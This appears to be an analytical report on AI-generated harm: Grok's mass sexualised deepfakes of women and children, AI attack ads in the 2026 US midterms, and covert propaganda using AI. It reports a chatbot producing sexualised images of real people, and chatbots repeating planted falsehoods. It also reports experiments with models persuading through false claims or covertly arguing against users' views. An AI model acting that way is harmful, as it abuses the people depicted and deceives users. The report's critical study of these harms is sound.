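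The 3 million figure counts sexualised images, whether or not they were nude or non-consensual, although *Who Gets Deepfaked?* (Shultz, 2026) describes it as a count of non-consensual deepfakes. CCDH called a photorealistic picture sexualised if it showed a person in a sexual position or situation, a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or sexual fluids. Musk's picture of himself in a bikini would therefore meet the definition. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* adds that CCDH did not take users' requests into account. The total may therefore include imaginary people generated from text and users' edits of their own photographs, and nobody knows how many of the images these make up.

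Excluding all swimwear images would also be wrong, because putting strangers in bikinis was a large part of the abuse. In one case from CCDH's sample, someone used Grok to turn a selfie that a child had taken before school into a picture of her in a bikini. The picture was still on X on 15 January, as were 29% of the sexualised images of children in the sample.

Conger and colleagues separately estimated that there were 1.8 million sexualised images of women. They ran 525,000 images from the first week of January through two AI models, one to detect women and one to classify images as sexual or not, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of images met both criteria, which gives 1.8 million when applied to all 4.4 million images. This total is lower than CCDH's partly because it excludes men and children and covers nine days instead of eleven.

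Other counts roughly agree with the estimate of 1.8 million. In AI Forensics' sample, 53% of images showed people in minimal clothing, and 81% of those people looked like women, or about 43% of all images. Researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressing images an hour over one day, 5 to 6 January, which would come to about 1.4 million over nine days. The estimate is therefore fairly solid as a count of sexualised images of women, but it too does not show how many of the women were real and had not consented.

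For comparison, MrDeepFakes hosted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Those videos were explicit, while many of Grok's pictures showed people in swimsuits, so the two counts aren't equal measures of harm. But MrDeepFakes had taken years to build its collection.

### From celebrities to private people

These totals don't show how many victims there are, because one person can appear in many images. Some of the women in the Grok pictures were actresses, musicians or influencers, while others seemed to be ordinary X users.

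Cui and colleagues found that 55.8% of the sexual fakes on the 4chan board they studied showed people who were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier research. They interpret this as a shift from public figures to people in the users' own social circles. Some such shift has very probably happened, since a single photograph is now enough to make a fake. But the difference between the two percentages doesn't measure its size, because they come from different kinds of site. Earlier researchers studied sites like MrDeepFakes, which allowed only fakes of celebrities and where the makers chose what to publish. The 4chan board, which closed in May 2026 according to Shultz, had no such rule, and people went there to request fakes of anyone they chose. A similar board in 2020 might also have had many fakes of private people.

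The 55.8% is also a share of images and videos, not of people. The board had fakes of 2,700 celebrities, and the 50 who appeared most often made up 38% of the celebrity items. Private people appear in only a few items each. They must therefore make up a larger share of the victims than of the images and videos.

The software that separated celebrities from everyone else correctly classified 88 of 100 test images. It applied the label "celebrity" only after a second check, so it may have mislabelled minor celebrities as private people more often than the reverse. Correcting for this could lower the 55.8% to around 50%, still far above 4.7%. Requests for private people also outnumbered those for celebrities by almost three to one.

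Researchers understandably missed this earlier, because a fake of somebody's colleague rarely leaves the thread where it was first posted. Fakes of famous actresses spread across the web, and journalists write about them. One celebrity appeared in 38 threads on this board alone.

Most targets, famous or not, are women. Of the board's sexual models that were trained to reproduce a specific person's likeness, 98.6% depicted female celebrities.

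### Members of parliament

Audits of politicians improve on all these samples because they start from a complete list of people and check which of them appear in sexual fakes. Between 16 and 20 July 2026, Shultz searched for the names of 5,872 members of the EU's national parliaments on 160 websites known for sexual deepfakes, leaked celebrity pictures or covert photographs of women. The search found 138 women and nine men, or about one woman in 14 and one man in 500. After adjusting for age, seniority, politics and other differences, Shultz estimated that women's odds of being found were 33 times men's. Women who were current or former ministers or party leaders were more exposed than their junior colleagues.

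In September, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, did the same for the 720 members of the European Parliament, using 200 websites. They found 46 women, about one in six of the female members, and four men. The higher rate doesn't necessarily mean people target these politicians more, because the second search covered 40 more sites.

These counts cover people "depicted in or associated with" such material, a much wider category than people with a sexual fake online. The breakdown for the European Parliament is below. Some members belong to more than one group.

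| What the search found | Members |
| --- | --- |
| A manipulated sexual image, still online | 8 |
| A page about the member with a link to a nudification tool | 22 |
| Another findable page about the member, source pictures, or a request for a fake | 11 |
| A search result whose page no longer works, or never had such content | 37 |
| A search result for a site that has since been taken down | 26 |

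All eight members with a live image were women. They were roughly one in 35 of the women, far below one in six. Some of the dead links may once have led to fake images, while others may be spam that used a politician's name to attract visitors. In the audit of national parliaments, eight of the nine men appeared only in dead search results, so the gap between men and women is probably even wider for live images.

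The searches rarely produced false matches. When Shultz tried 100 invented names, only seven returned results, and those seven happened to match the names of adult performers. But the searches will have missed every fake in a private chat or on a page that didn't name the politician. *Deepfake Pornography Targeting Members of Congress*, the American Sunlight Project audit that Ding and colleagues cite, found a similar imbalance in the United States across more than 35,000 items.

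### Schoolchildren

The best evidence about children comes from surveying them. Thorn, an American child-protection non-profit, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 for a 2025 report on deepfake nudes. About one in 17 said that somebody had made a deepfake nude of them, and one in eight said they knew someone this had happened to.

In February 2026 UNICEF, the UN children's agency, published figures from a study estimating that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their pictures turned into sexual deepfakes in the past year. In some of these countries, this happened to one child in 25.

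In a 2024 report by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US policy group, 15% of the high-school students surveyed said they knew of a sexual deepfake of somebody connected with their school in the previous school year. This can't be converted into a number of victims, because hundreds of students may hear about a single picture. It is a better guide to how many students go to a school where this has happened, or where they believe it has.

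Self-reports can understate or overstate these rates. Children who don't know about a fake can't report it, and some who do know will be too ashamed to say so. A few joking or careless answers can also noticeably inflate a rate of 4% or 6%. Even at half these rates, many teenagers would be victims of sexual fakes, and celebrities would be a tiny minority of all victims.

### What the images do to people

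Most evidence of psychological harm is testimony. An online creator targeted by Grok users told The Cut that it was "scary" and felt like a digital version of a sexual assault, according to Harrison Dupré. Other users had the chatbot put women, including a Holocaust survivor, in bikinis with swastikas on them. Such accounts show that the harm is real and can be severe, but not how common it is, because the people who speak to reporters are not a random sample of victims. To find that out, researchers would have to compare victims with similar people who weren't targeted, and few such studies exist for synthetic images.

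The Grok testimony is still good evidence for the disputed claim that a fake can hurt someone even when everybody knows it is fake. A chatbot's account posted the pictures, usually in the same public thread as the request, so few viewers can have been deceived. The women were distressed anyway. This fits the view that the central harm comes from the lack of consent and not from deception (see, for example, Mahr, 2026, *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power*). In Thorn's survey of young people, 84% said that deepfake nudes harm the person shown.

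Much less is known about images that nobody shares. People who never learn of a picture can't be distressed by it, and surveys of victims miss them, but they still face the risk that it will get out. In the Tennessee lawsuit, the abusers started from yearbook and homecoming photographs of one of the girls, and the sexual images they made later spread online. The possibility of being targeted can also trouble people who haven't been. In some of the countries in UNICEF's study, up to two-thirds of children said they worried that somebody might use AI to make sexual fakes of them.

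Blackmailers can also use a fake before anyone else has seen it. In 2023 the FBI warned that extortionists were taking ordinary pictures from people's social media accounts, turning them into sexual images and threatening to send these to the victims' relatives or social media friends. The FBI said victims had begun to report this more often, but it did not give a rate. Extortionists used to have to steal a real intimate picture or trick the victim into sending one, but now they can threaten somebody who has never taken one. The threat works even if the victim could prove that the picture is fake, because people would see the picture before the proof.

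HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, found that 22% of women in politics who had experienced digital violence had considered leaving politics, as cited by Shultz and colleagues. This is the best available figure on withdrawal from public life, but "digital violence" includes threats and insults as well as deepfakes, and the women who considered leaving may not have left. Zamfir (2025), in *Violence against women active in politics in the EU*, a briefing for the European Parliament, concludes that violence discourages many women from entering politics, but this conclusion also concerns violence in general.

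The evidence on deepfakes in particular is again mostly testimony. In *How a deepfake almost ruined my political career*, Cara Hunter, a politician in Northern Ireland, describes becoming the victim of one a few weeks before an election. She stayed in politics and now campaigns on the subject. Women who left politics, or never stood for election, are less likely to give talks about deepfakes, so testimony may understate this harm. Researchers could use the parliamentary audits to measure it by checking, at the next elections, whether the women with live images stand again as often as their colleagues.

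## What has AI changed in political advertising?

Political ads are easier to study than sexual fakes because their sponsors want people to see them. US campaigns were slow to use AI in their ads. A November 2025 study by the Center for Democracy and Technology found that campaigns had been wary of generative AI because they expected the press and voters to react badly. They became less cautious in the months before the November 2026 midterm elections.

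### How many ads used AI

The Wesleyan Media Project (2026), a university research group that tracks political advertising, published a first count of AI ads in May and a much larger one in September. Both counts cover broadcast television, streaming and online ads that the researchers knew were generated or enhanced with AI.

| | 28 May | 4 September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ads identified | 33 | 164 |
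| Spending on them | $19.7 million | just under $80 million |
| Share of ads from the Republican side | 70% | 80% |
| Share of ads from the Democratic side | 18% | 11% |
| Share of ads with no AI disclaimer | 52% | 69% |

By mid-October the New York Times put spending on AI-generated ads at $137 million, according to Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026). Ten days earlier, the project's directors had put it at $80 million in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (Ridout, Fowler and Franz, 2026). Spending did not necessarily rise by $57 million in ten days, because the directors were probably using the September data and the newspaper may have counted differently.

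To find the ads, the researchers followed news reports, searched for AI disclaimers and used information from AdImpact, a company that tracks ad spending. Their coders also flagged ads that looked AI-made, and the team then tried to confirm that AI was used. The coders had just started in May, so some of the growth since then comes from a more thorough search.

The change in method also affects the figures for disclaimers. Searching for disclaimers overrepresents ads that have them, and the May list relied more heavily on that search. So the rise from 52% to 69% in the share of ads without a disclaimer doesn't show that campaigns became less open about using AI. The true share may well be above 69%, because unlabelled ads are the easiest to miss.

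The count is a minimum because no federal law requires a label, and an AI-made background or crowd can easily escape notice. The platforms' public ad archives are little help. For CSMaP's *When it Comes to Understanding AI’s Impact on Elections*, researchers at New York University searched Meta's and Google's archives by eye for a small grey line reading "digitally created", because the data they could export didn't include the labels. Their whole collection of AI uses in elections came to 71 examples.

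Known AI ads made up a small share of political ad spending. In May they accounted for about 1% of the nearly $2 billion that campaigns and outside groups had spent on races for Congress and governor. AdImpact forecast $10.84 billion of political advertising for the whole election cycle, according to Axios' *2026 midterm elections projected to set new advertising record* (2025), and later raised its forecast to $11.6 billion. The $137 million is about 1.2% of the higher figure. Even if the real amount were three times as large, it would be less than 4%.

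That share would be much higher if it included every ad whose makers used AI at any stage, such as drafting a script. In a 2026 survey by the American Association of Political Consultants, 59% of consultants said they used AI at least weekly, but only 15% named generating creative content as a valuable use, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026). Spending figures also leave out people who see these videos through unpaid posts on social media, and they may be a large part of the audience.

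### Why most of them were Republican

Part of the gap between the parties could come from how the researchers found the ads. Sponsors used AI almost exclusively to attack opponents, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026). An ad that uses AI to flatter its own candidate is less conspicuous than a fake of a well-known opponent, which attracts news coverage. In February the Democrat Jasmine Crockett, then running for the Senate in Texas, released an ad that ended with her surrounded by a huge crowd. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that Google's chatbot Gemini identified that image as made with Google's AI. Crockett's campaign replied that the ad had taken "hundreds of hours of real craft", but did not say whether it had used AI.

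But the difference is too large for this to be the main explanation. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reported that Democrats, with few exceptions, weren't using AI in ads as of April, and that many of the party's operatives worried about privacy and their own jobs. The best-known exception was California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who often posted AI videos mocking President Trump.

Consultants' ethical views also differ by party, but much less than the ads do. In the consultants' survey, 68% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats thought it ethical to make an ad entirely with AI if the sponsor disclosed it. For an undisclosed ad, the figures were 20% and 11%. Trump's example may matter more. His administration regularly publishes AI images, which Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy and Technology described to the fact-checking site PolitiFact as "a really normalizing force".

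### What the ads showed

James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, was one of the most frequent targets. The ads about him vary considerably in how much of their content is made up.

In March the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), the party's campaign organisation for Senate races, released an 85-second video in which a lifelike James Talarico seems to read out his old social media posts. The posts were real, and most dated from 2021 and were about race, religion and transgender issues. But the video added made-up remarks between them, such as "oh, this one is so touching". Dale, in *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico as phony videos proliferate*, found no evidence that Talarico had ever praised his posts this way. A source familiar with the committee's thinking defended the ad as Talarico's real words in visual form, but had no comment on the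 added lines.

A narrator introduced the video as a "dramatic reading". The words "AI GENERATED" appeared in a bottom corner for almost the whole video, but they were tiny and faint for most of that time. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, said he missed the label the first time he watched and doubted that most people would immediately recognise the video as fake.

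Without AI, the committee could have shown the posts on screen while a narrator read them, as attack ads have long done with an opponent's writing. It could also have hired an actor, but viewers would have seen that the actor was not Talarico. Editing real footage by hand could not have made Talarico speak new sentences to the camera for over a minute. The AI version used the same quotations but gave viewers the false impression that Talarico was saying them now, with evident pleasure, when the posts were several years old.

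Citizens for Sanity, a conservative group, released the second ad in June. It shows Talarico in a dress like Julie Andrews's in *The Sound of Music*, singing a parody of "My Favorite Things" about changing children's gender. Few viewers probably believed he really sang this, so the ad works as a caricature, and an actor in a wig could have performed the same joke.

A caricature can still mislead people about a candidate's policies. *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026), the PolitiFact article that quotes Linzer, points out that Talarico had said in an interview that month that he opposed gender reassignment surgery for minors. Another ad from the group showed Talarico at a border fence, rolling out a mat that welcomed everybody, while armed men cheered. The ad left out the lock from his actual statement, which was that the border should have "a giant welcome mat out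 front, and a lock on the door".

In September, Ken Paxton, Talarico's Republican opponent, released a third kind of fake, in which a synthetic Talarico delivers remarks based on things Talarico really said about God, Christianity and biological sex. Walker (2026) reports in *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* that the ad changed some of the wording and dropped some of the context. This is harder to correct than a complete invention because Talarico's campaign would have had to admit to much of the speech while explaining which words were false.

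An ad from Georgia was more plainly deceptive. The campaign of Mike Collins, a Republican hoping to challenge Senator Jon Ossoff, made a video in which Ossoff appears to admit that he voted to keep the government shut down. When told that this would hurt farmers, he says, "I've only seen a farm on Instagram." Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) describes this and other ads with invented quotations. Unlike the song, the line is something a careless politician might conceivably say, so a viewer could easily remember it as a real quotation.

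Most of the false claims in these ads did not depend on AI. Paxton and other critics had already misrepresented the border remark by cutting it short, which made it a cheapfake. AI adds the opponent's own face and voice. This matters most in the Ossoff video, which makes Ossoff seem to confess. A narrator making the same claim would have sounded like a political enemy describing him.

### What AI saves

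Campaigns rarely reveal what an ad cost to make, so the saving is hard to estimate. Adrian Shelley of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, told Tuquero that falsehoods like those about Talarico used to "require a full movie studio", and that few candidates would have gone to the trouble.

*We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, an analysis of AI use in elections around the world in 2024, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. For each case in a collection compiled by the magazine Wired, it estimated what similar content would have cost without AI. Half of the uses weren't deceptive, and the deceptive ones would have been cheap to replicate by other means. A good impressionist could have recorded the 2024 phone message in which a cloned voice of President Biden urged people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. Photoshop would have been enough to make the fake pictures of Trump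 hugging the health official Anthony Fauci that Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign mixed with real ones in 2023.

Both views can be right, because they concern different kinds of fakes. Misleading claims, doctored stills and imitated voices were already cheap to produce in 2024 and still are. The 2026 ads used much more convincing video of particular politicians lasting a minute or more, which was not cheap to produce in 2024. Shelley's comparison therefore fits the NRSC video better than it fits the song, which a small cast could have filmed in a day.

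Speed may matter as much as money. Citizens for Sanity posted six AI ads about Talarico over several days in June, including the song, the border scene and one with Talarico as a ragged street preacher. Filming those would have required a separate set and costume for each. AI also makes it easier to reply in kind. Paxton released an AI video of Senator John Cornyn, then his rival for the Republican nomination, dancing with Crockett. Cornyn's campaign answered with an AI video of Paxton in a convertible with two women captioned as mistresses.

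For a large campaign, though, production is often only a small part of an ad's cost. Sponsors of the 164 ads in the September count had spent an average of about $490,000 on each, and Citizens for Sanity announced a six-figure purchase to run a 15-second song. AI doesn't make airtime cheaper. If it saved $50,000 on producing an ad that cost $500,000 to run, the sponsor could buy 10% more exposure, which would help but hardly transform a campaign.

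The saving matters more in local races, where a professionally filmed ad might take up most of the budget. In February, one Virginia county's Republican committee released three AI ads against the state's governor, Abigail Spanberger. One mixed real footage of a speech with generated clips in which Spanberger seems to promise "commie socialist Marxism". A candidate for the Texas state legislature mocked her opponent's voting record in a video with synthetic versions of Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping. Few candidates for such offices could have afforded anything similar before. Local races also get less press coverage, so a false ad is less likely to be corrected quickly.

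### Did the ads work?

In an October poll by Scripps News and Talker Research, 43% of voters said that AI ads had fooled them during the campaign (Rafferty, 2026, *43% of voters say they've been fooled by AI ads this campaign*). This is weak evidence of how many people the ads deceived. People can report being fooled only if they later found out, so the figure leaves out anyone who still believes a fake. It also includes anyone who wrongly concluded that a genuine ad was AI-made. A voter who briefly believed that Talarico had read out his posts may not have changed their vote.

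Researchers at Utah Valley University asked 632 Americans how they would vote on a fictional ballot measure, showed each of them one of four videos, and then asked again. The videos for and against the measure each included one with a real speaker and one with a deepfake. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in how far the real and deepfake videos moved opinions, according to KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* (2026). Almost 60% of those who saw a deepfake thought it was real, as did 50% of those who saw a real video.

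That article's headline overstates the result. If the sample was evenly divided, about 316 people saw a real video and 316 a fake one. In groups of that size, results for two equally persuasive videos could easily differ by five percentage points by chance, and a real five-point difference could easily go unnoticed. So the experiment shows that synthetic speakers weren't dramatically less persuasive than real ones, but not that the two were equally persuasive.

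The study also differed from the midterm ads in two ways. Its ballot measure was invented, so nobody could have had a firm opinion about it, whereas many Texans had already made up their minds about Talarico. Its speakers argued for a policy, while the typical AI ad in the midterms made an opponent look bad. The result is therefore more relevant to a campaign that wants to save money with a synthetic presenter than to one that wants to fake a clip of a rival speaking.

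Other evidence suggests that AI can make an ad less effective. Greenwood (2026) reports in *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds* that consumers were more likely to prefer ads made by people. In a test by the foundation of the political consultants' association, viewers trusted a video less when it had an AI disclaimer. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Walker that Paxton might have done better to present Talarico's quotations without AI, because the AI version risked associating Paxton with a technology that voters on both sides distrust.

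However, the philosopher Cailin O'Connor told Walker that seeing a public figure do something bad can leave viewers with negative feelings about that person even if they know the scene is synthetic. This is plausible, and caricature has always worked this way, but neither the Utah experiment nor the Scripps poll tested it. Researchers could test this by showing people an obviously fake attack ad and measuring their view of its target a few weeks later.

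Some ads may also have had purposes other than changing votes. A shocking video can get news coverage, and repeated coverage spreads its message for free. FiftyPlusOne speculates that many AI videos mainly entertain people who already support the candidate, which can bring in followers and donations.

The election seemed to show clearly that AI ads hadn't swayed voters. Talarico won, and Republicans, who had produced most of the AI ads, suffered heavy losses at every level. National Public Radio's post-election review, Javaid (2026), *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, states the same conclusion in its title.

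Election results can't show whether AI attack ads work, because nobody knows what would have happened without them. The ads might cut a candidate's winning margin from five points to three, in which case they worked even though the candidate won. They might also backfire and raise the margin from three points to five. The candidate wins in both cases, so the win alone doesn't show which effect the ads had.

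Comparing the two parties' results doesn't show much about whether AI ads work either. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, so Republicans would probably have done badly whatever ads they ran. Campaigns also attack the opponents who worry them most, so heavily deepfaked candidates may win more often because they were stronger to begin with. Known AI ads make up only around 1% of spending, so even if they were very effective, their impact would be hard to detect in national results.

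A campaign could measure an AI ad's effect by withholding it from randomly chosen areas and comparing opinion there with opinion where it ran. To isolate the effect of AI, it would also need to show other areas a conventional ad with the same message. Without such a comparison, the fairest reading of the midterms is that AI ads had no effect large enough to be obvious.

Republican strategists have not given up on the method despite the losses. They told Javaid that campaigns were still learning how to use AI and had much left to try. In the broadcast version, *Postmortem of AI ads* (2026), Javaid reports that data that AI companies gathered during this election will help them aim future ads at narrow audiences.

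## Has AI made covert propaganda larger or more persuasive?

Covert campaigns hide their sponsors, whereas anyone can look up who paid for a political ad. Researchers can therefore study only the covert operations that somebody has caught, and those may not be the best ones.

People who say that AI has strengthened propaganda may mean that it has increased output, reach, persuasiveness or tailoring. Output is how much a campaign produces. Reach is how many people outside the campaign's own accounts see it. Persuasiveness is how far an item changes the views of someone who sees it, and tailoring is how closely the message fits that person. A campaign's total effect on opinion is roughly the number of people it reaches multiplied by the average change in their views, so making ten times as many posts has no effect if nobody reads them.

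### Output

Large-scale propaganda used to require a large staff. During the 2016 US election, 400 people at Russia's Internet Research Agency (IRA) produced blogs, memes, comments and fake personas. At its height the operation published almost 1,000 items a week, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*.

The best evidence of what AI changes comes from DCWeekly, a Russian influence operation's website that posed as an American news outlet with invented journalists. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) collected nearly everything on the site before the BBC and Clemson University exposed it in December 2023. Their paper, *Generative propaganda*, analyses the 22,889 articles the site published from April to November of that year, about 94 a day.

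Until 20 September 2023, the operators copied articles word for word, mostly from the partisan site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT, and replaced the source's name with their own site's. From that day they used OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite articles, mainly from Fox News and Russian state media. They sometimes forgot to delete the model's notes, including one that the article favoured "Republicans and Trump" and showed Democrats in a negative light. They also used the model to score news stories for importance, presumably to help choose which ones to use.

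After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had during the busier part of the earlier period. Wack and colleagues chose that baseline because the site had slowed down in the two months before it adopted AI, and using those months would have exaggerated the increase. They could not rule out that something else changed at the same time, such as the site's staff or budget.

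AI more likely raised output by giving the operators more articles to choose from than by saving writing time, since copying an article takes almost no time. Before, they could use only stories that already had the right slant. Afterwards, they could also take a neutral story and have the model add the slant, or take one in Russian and have the model translate it.

The site's range of subjects also changed. A language model rated how likely each article was to mention guns, and the average score rose from 0.29 in June to 0.69 in October. The average score for crime rose from 0.61 to 0.83. The war between Israel and Hamas began that October, but both increases remained after the researchers controlled for mentions of Israel and Ukraine.

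The paper's other measure of range is less convincing. The researchers used software to estimate what proportion, pᵢ, of each article belonged to each of 28 topics, then calculated the article's entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. Entropy is zero for an article about a single topic and rises as the article divides more evenly among several. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, which the paper calls almost double but is closer to one and a half times. This average only measures how mixed each article was, so a site that ran one article purely about guns and the next purely about football would score zero, however many subjects it covered.

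To find out whether quality had suffered, Wack and colleagues surveyed 880 American adults using ten randomly chosen articles about the war in Ukraine from each period. Articles from both periods made readers considerably more likely to agree with the main claim. The articles copied from human writers were slightly more persuasive than the GPT-3 versions, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Readers found the site equally credible in both periods.

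Most of these articles were probably there to make the site look real to anyone who clicked on a link. The site's more important purpose was to publish over a dozen invented stories, largely about Ukrainian corruption. Tens of thousands of people on social media, including members of the US Congress, repeated an invented story that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought luxury yachts. A propagandist can easily write a dozen stories by hand, so AI was more useful for producing the thousands of ordinary articles around them.

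### Reach

Clemson researchers have since measured how far such stories spread. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) is an interview with two of them, Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill. Their team tracked 11 invented stories about Zelensky's supposed extravagance, each containing a word that people had hardly ever used alongside his name, such as "Cartier". They calculated what share of the X posts mentioning Zelensky also contained that word. In the week after a story appeared, it accounted for about 8% of posts about Zelensky, on average.

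That share is high for a made-up story, but it measures what people talked about, not what they believed. A post that mocks or debunks the Cartier story contains the same words as one that spreads it. The researchers also chose well-documented stories, and stories that spread widely are more likely to be documented, so the average across all the campaign's stories is probably lower.

AI may have had little to do with this success. Linvill explained that the campaign usually relied on social media influencers to pass each story to communities that wanted to believe it, and that ordinary users then repeated it without knowing where it came from. Ben Nimmo of OpenAI similarly told Michigan Public (2024) that AI helps propagandists write and translate more, but does not put the result in front of people in a credible way.

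Campaigns that rely heavily on AI have mostly failed to attract an audience. *Cheap Tricks*, a Graphika report (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), reviewed nine operations. Four were pro-Russian, four promoted China or probably originated there, and one promoted India. AI let them produce more material faster, but the material was still poor, and few people outside their own networks liked, shared or commented on it.

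Many of the mistakes were easy to spot. A network very likely based in China used AI to summarise and translate articles from Chinese state television, but left the broadcaster's logo on some of the pictures. CopyCop, a Russian operation that set up more than 200 websites in 2025, sometimes left its instructions to the model in published articles. The pro-India channels gave Oprah Winfrey and Barack Obama synthetic voices that did not sound much like them.

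However, likes and comments are an imperfect guide to reach. About 30 pro-China YouTube channels in the review had 120 million views across about 4,500 videos, or roughly 27,000 per video, yet some of the videos had no comments. Automated accounts may have inflated the views, or many people may have watched without responding. France's agency for countering foreign interference also concluded that CopyCop had achieved very high visibility, although its posts got little engagement. The review was also limited to operations that somebody had exposed, which favours careless ones.

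Cases from 2026 mostly look similar. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a campaign of Chinese origin that tried to exploit Americans' worries about new data centres. Linked accounts falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. Most of the posts OpenAI found had little or no visible engagement, and it saw no sign that real accounts with large followings had spread the false claims. As a target of the campaign, OpenAI might have been tempted to exaggerate the threat, which makes its finding of little effect more credible.

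In August, OpenAI described a Russian operation that promoted a supposed expert institute in Israel (*Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, 2026). ChatGPT helped write the social media posts that sent readers to the institute's website, according to Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*. It had not written the website's articles, some of which were years old or credited to the wrong people. This is nearly the reverse of DCWeekly, where AI wrote the website and people spread the stories. Other propagandists use AI for planning. DiResta's *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) reports that Iranian state propagandists have had the chatbot Claude draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns.

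There is some evidence that the quality of covert propaganda is improving. Two Six Technologies' *More sophistication, less slop* compares posts from pro-Russia and pro-China accounts on X in 2024, 2025 and 2026, and finds that the accounts increasingly use AI for pictures and translation. According to the Odessa Journal, the number of original posts with images more than quadrupled in the pro-Russia accounts and doubled in the pro-China ones. Two Six Technologies sells this kind of analysis, so it has a commercial interest in presenting the campaigns as capable. Better posts also do not necessarily have more readers.

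Chatbots could help propagandists get around the problem of distribution, because people who ask a chatbot a question already intend to read the answer. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated appeared online and falsely accused the Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, links the video to Russia and reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its falsehoods.

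Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports a test of two chatbots on contested subjects that mainstream news outlets barely cover. About 70% of each chatbot's 128 answers repeated false or contested claims from websites that the Russian government runs or that support it. The researchers picked subjects on which the chatbots had few other sources to search, so the rate for ordinary questions must be far lower. But a propagandist can create such a subject by inventing a story, since at first only the propagandist's own websites will cover it.

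### Persuasiveness

In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of whether AI propaganda works on people who read it. They took six English-language articles from covert campaigns that had probably served Russia or Iran and had a model write its own versions. They surveyed 8,221 Americans, according to Stanford HAI, a research institute. The AI versions were about as persuasive as the originals, and Wack and colleagues later found the same with DCWeekly's articles.

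Newer models are more persuasive than people when they can hold a conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI models and several groups of people argue for positions on British policy in typed chats that lasted a median of 14 minutes. Their chat partners rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after. The table shows how many points each human group moved opinion, compared with a non-political chat, and how many points further AI moved it.

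| Human persuaders | Points moved | AI's lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI was more persuasive mainly because it wrote more. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it lost its lead over the coached debaters, and the number of factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion well, and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

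*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) gives further reason to worry about propaganda. In its experiment, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. The model could raise or lower belief in the theory. Telling it to use only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the conspiracy, and a later correction reversed the increase in belief. Participants who had heard the case for the conspiracy also did little to spread it in mock social media posts.

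The effects that Hackenburg and colleagues measured had mostly faded when they contacted participants again five to ten months later. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Few people would spend 14 minutes talking with a propagandist. If a campaign persuaded one voter in a hundred to have such a conversation and moved each of them by 13 points, the average opinion of all voters would move by 0.13 points, and about 0.02 points of that shift would remain several months later. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) reports that the psychologist David Rand made the same objection to similar experiments, saying that chatbots can persuade only people who engage with them.

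A covert campaign might avoid this problem by slipping its arguments into conversations people were going to have anyway. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this on 3,160 people over eight weeks in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. One group used a chatbot that, without telling them, argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

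Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for the policy by the equivalent of one percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. On the study's finer attitude scale, the effects were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations, so the open conversation's effect was about eleven times as large. If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, and a raw difference of 0.034 between two groups of that size could easily be due to chance.

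This does not mean that people resist persuasion better when they don't notice it, because the covert chatbot had much less time to argue. The open conversation was entirely about the policy, whereas the covert chatbot had to wait for the subject to come up, and few people discuss economic policy with a chatbot every day. Someone who discussed politics with a chatbot every evening would be more exposed than the participants in this experiment. Hiding the purpose probably makes each minute of conversation more persuasive. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that telling people a chatbot meant to persuade them made it less persuasive on all 60 policy issues tested, by an estimated two points or more on each.

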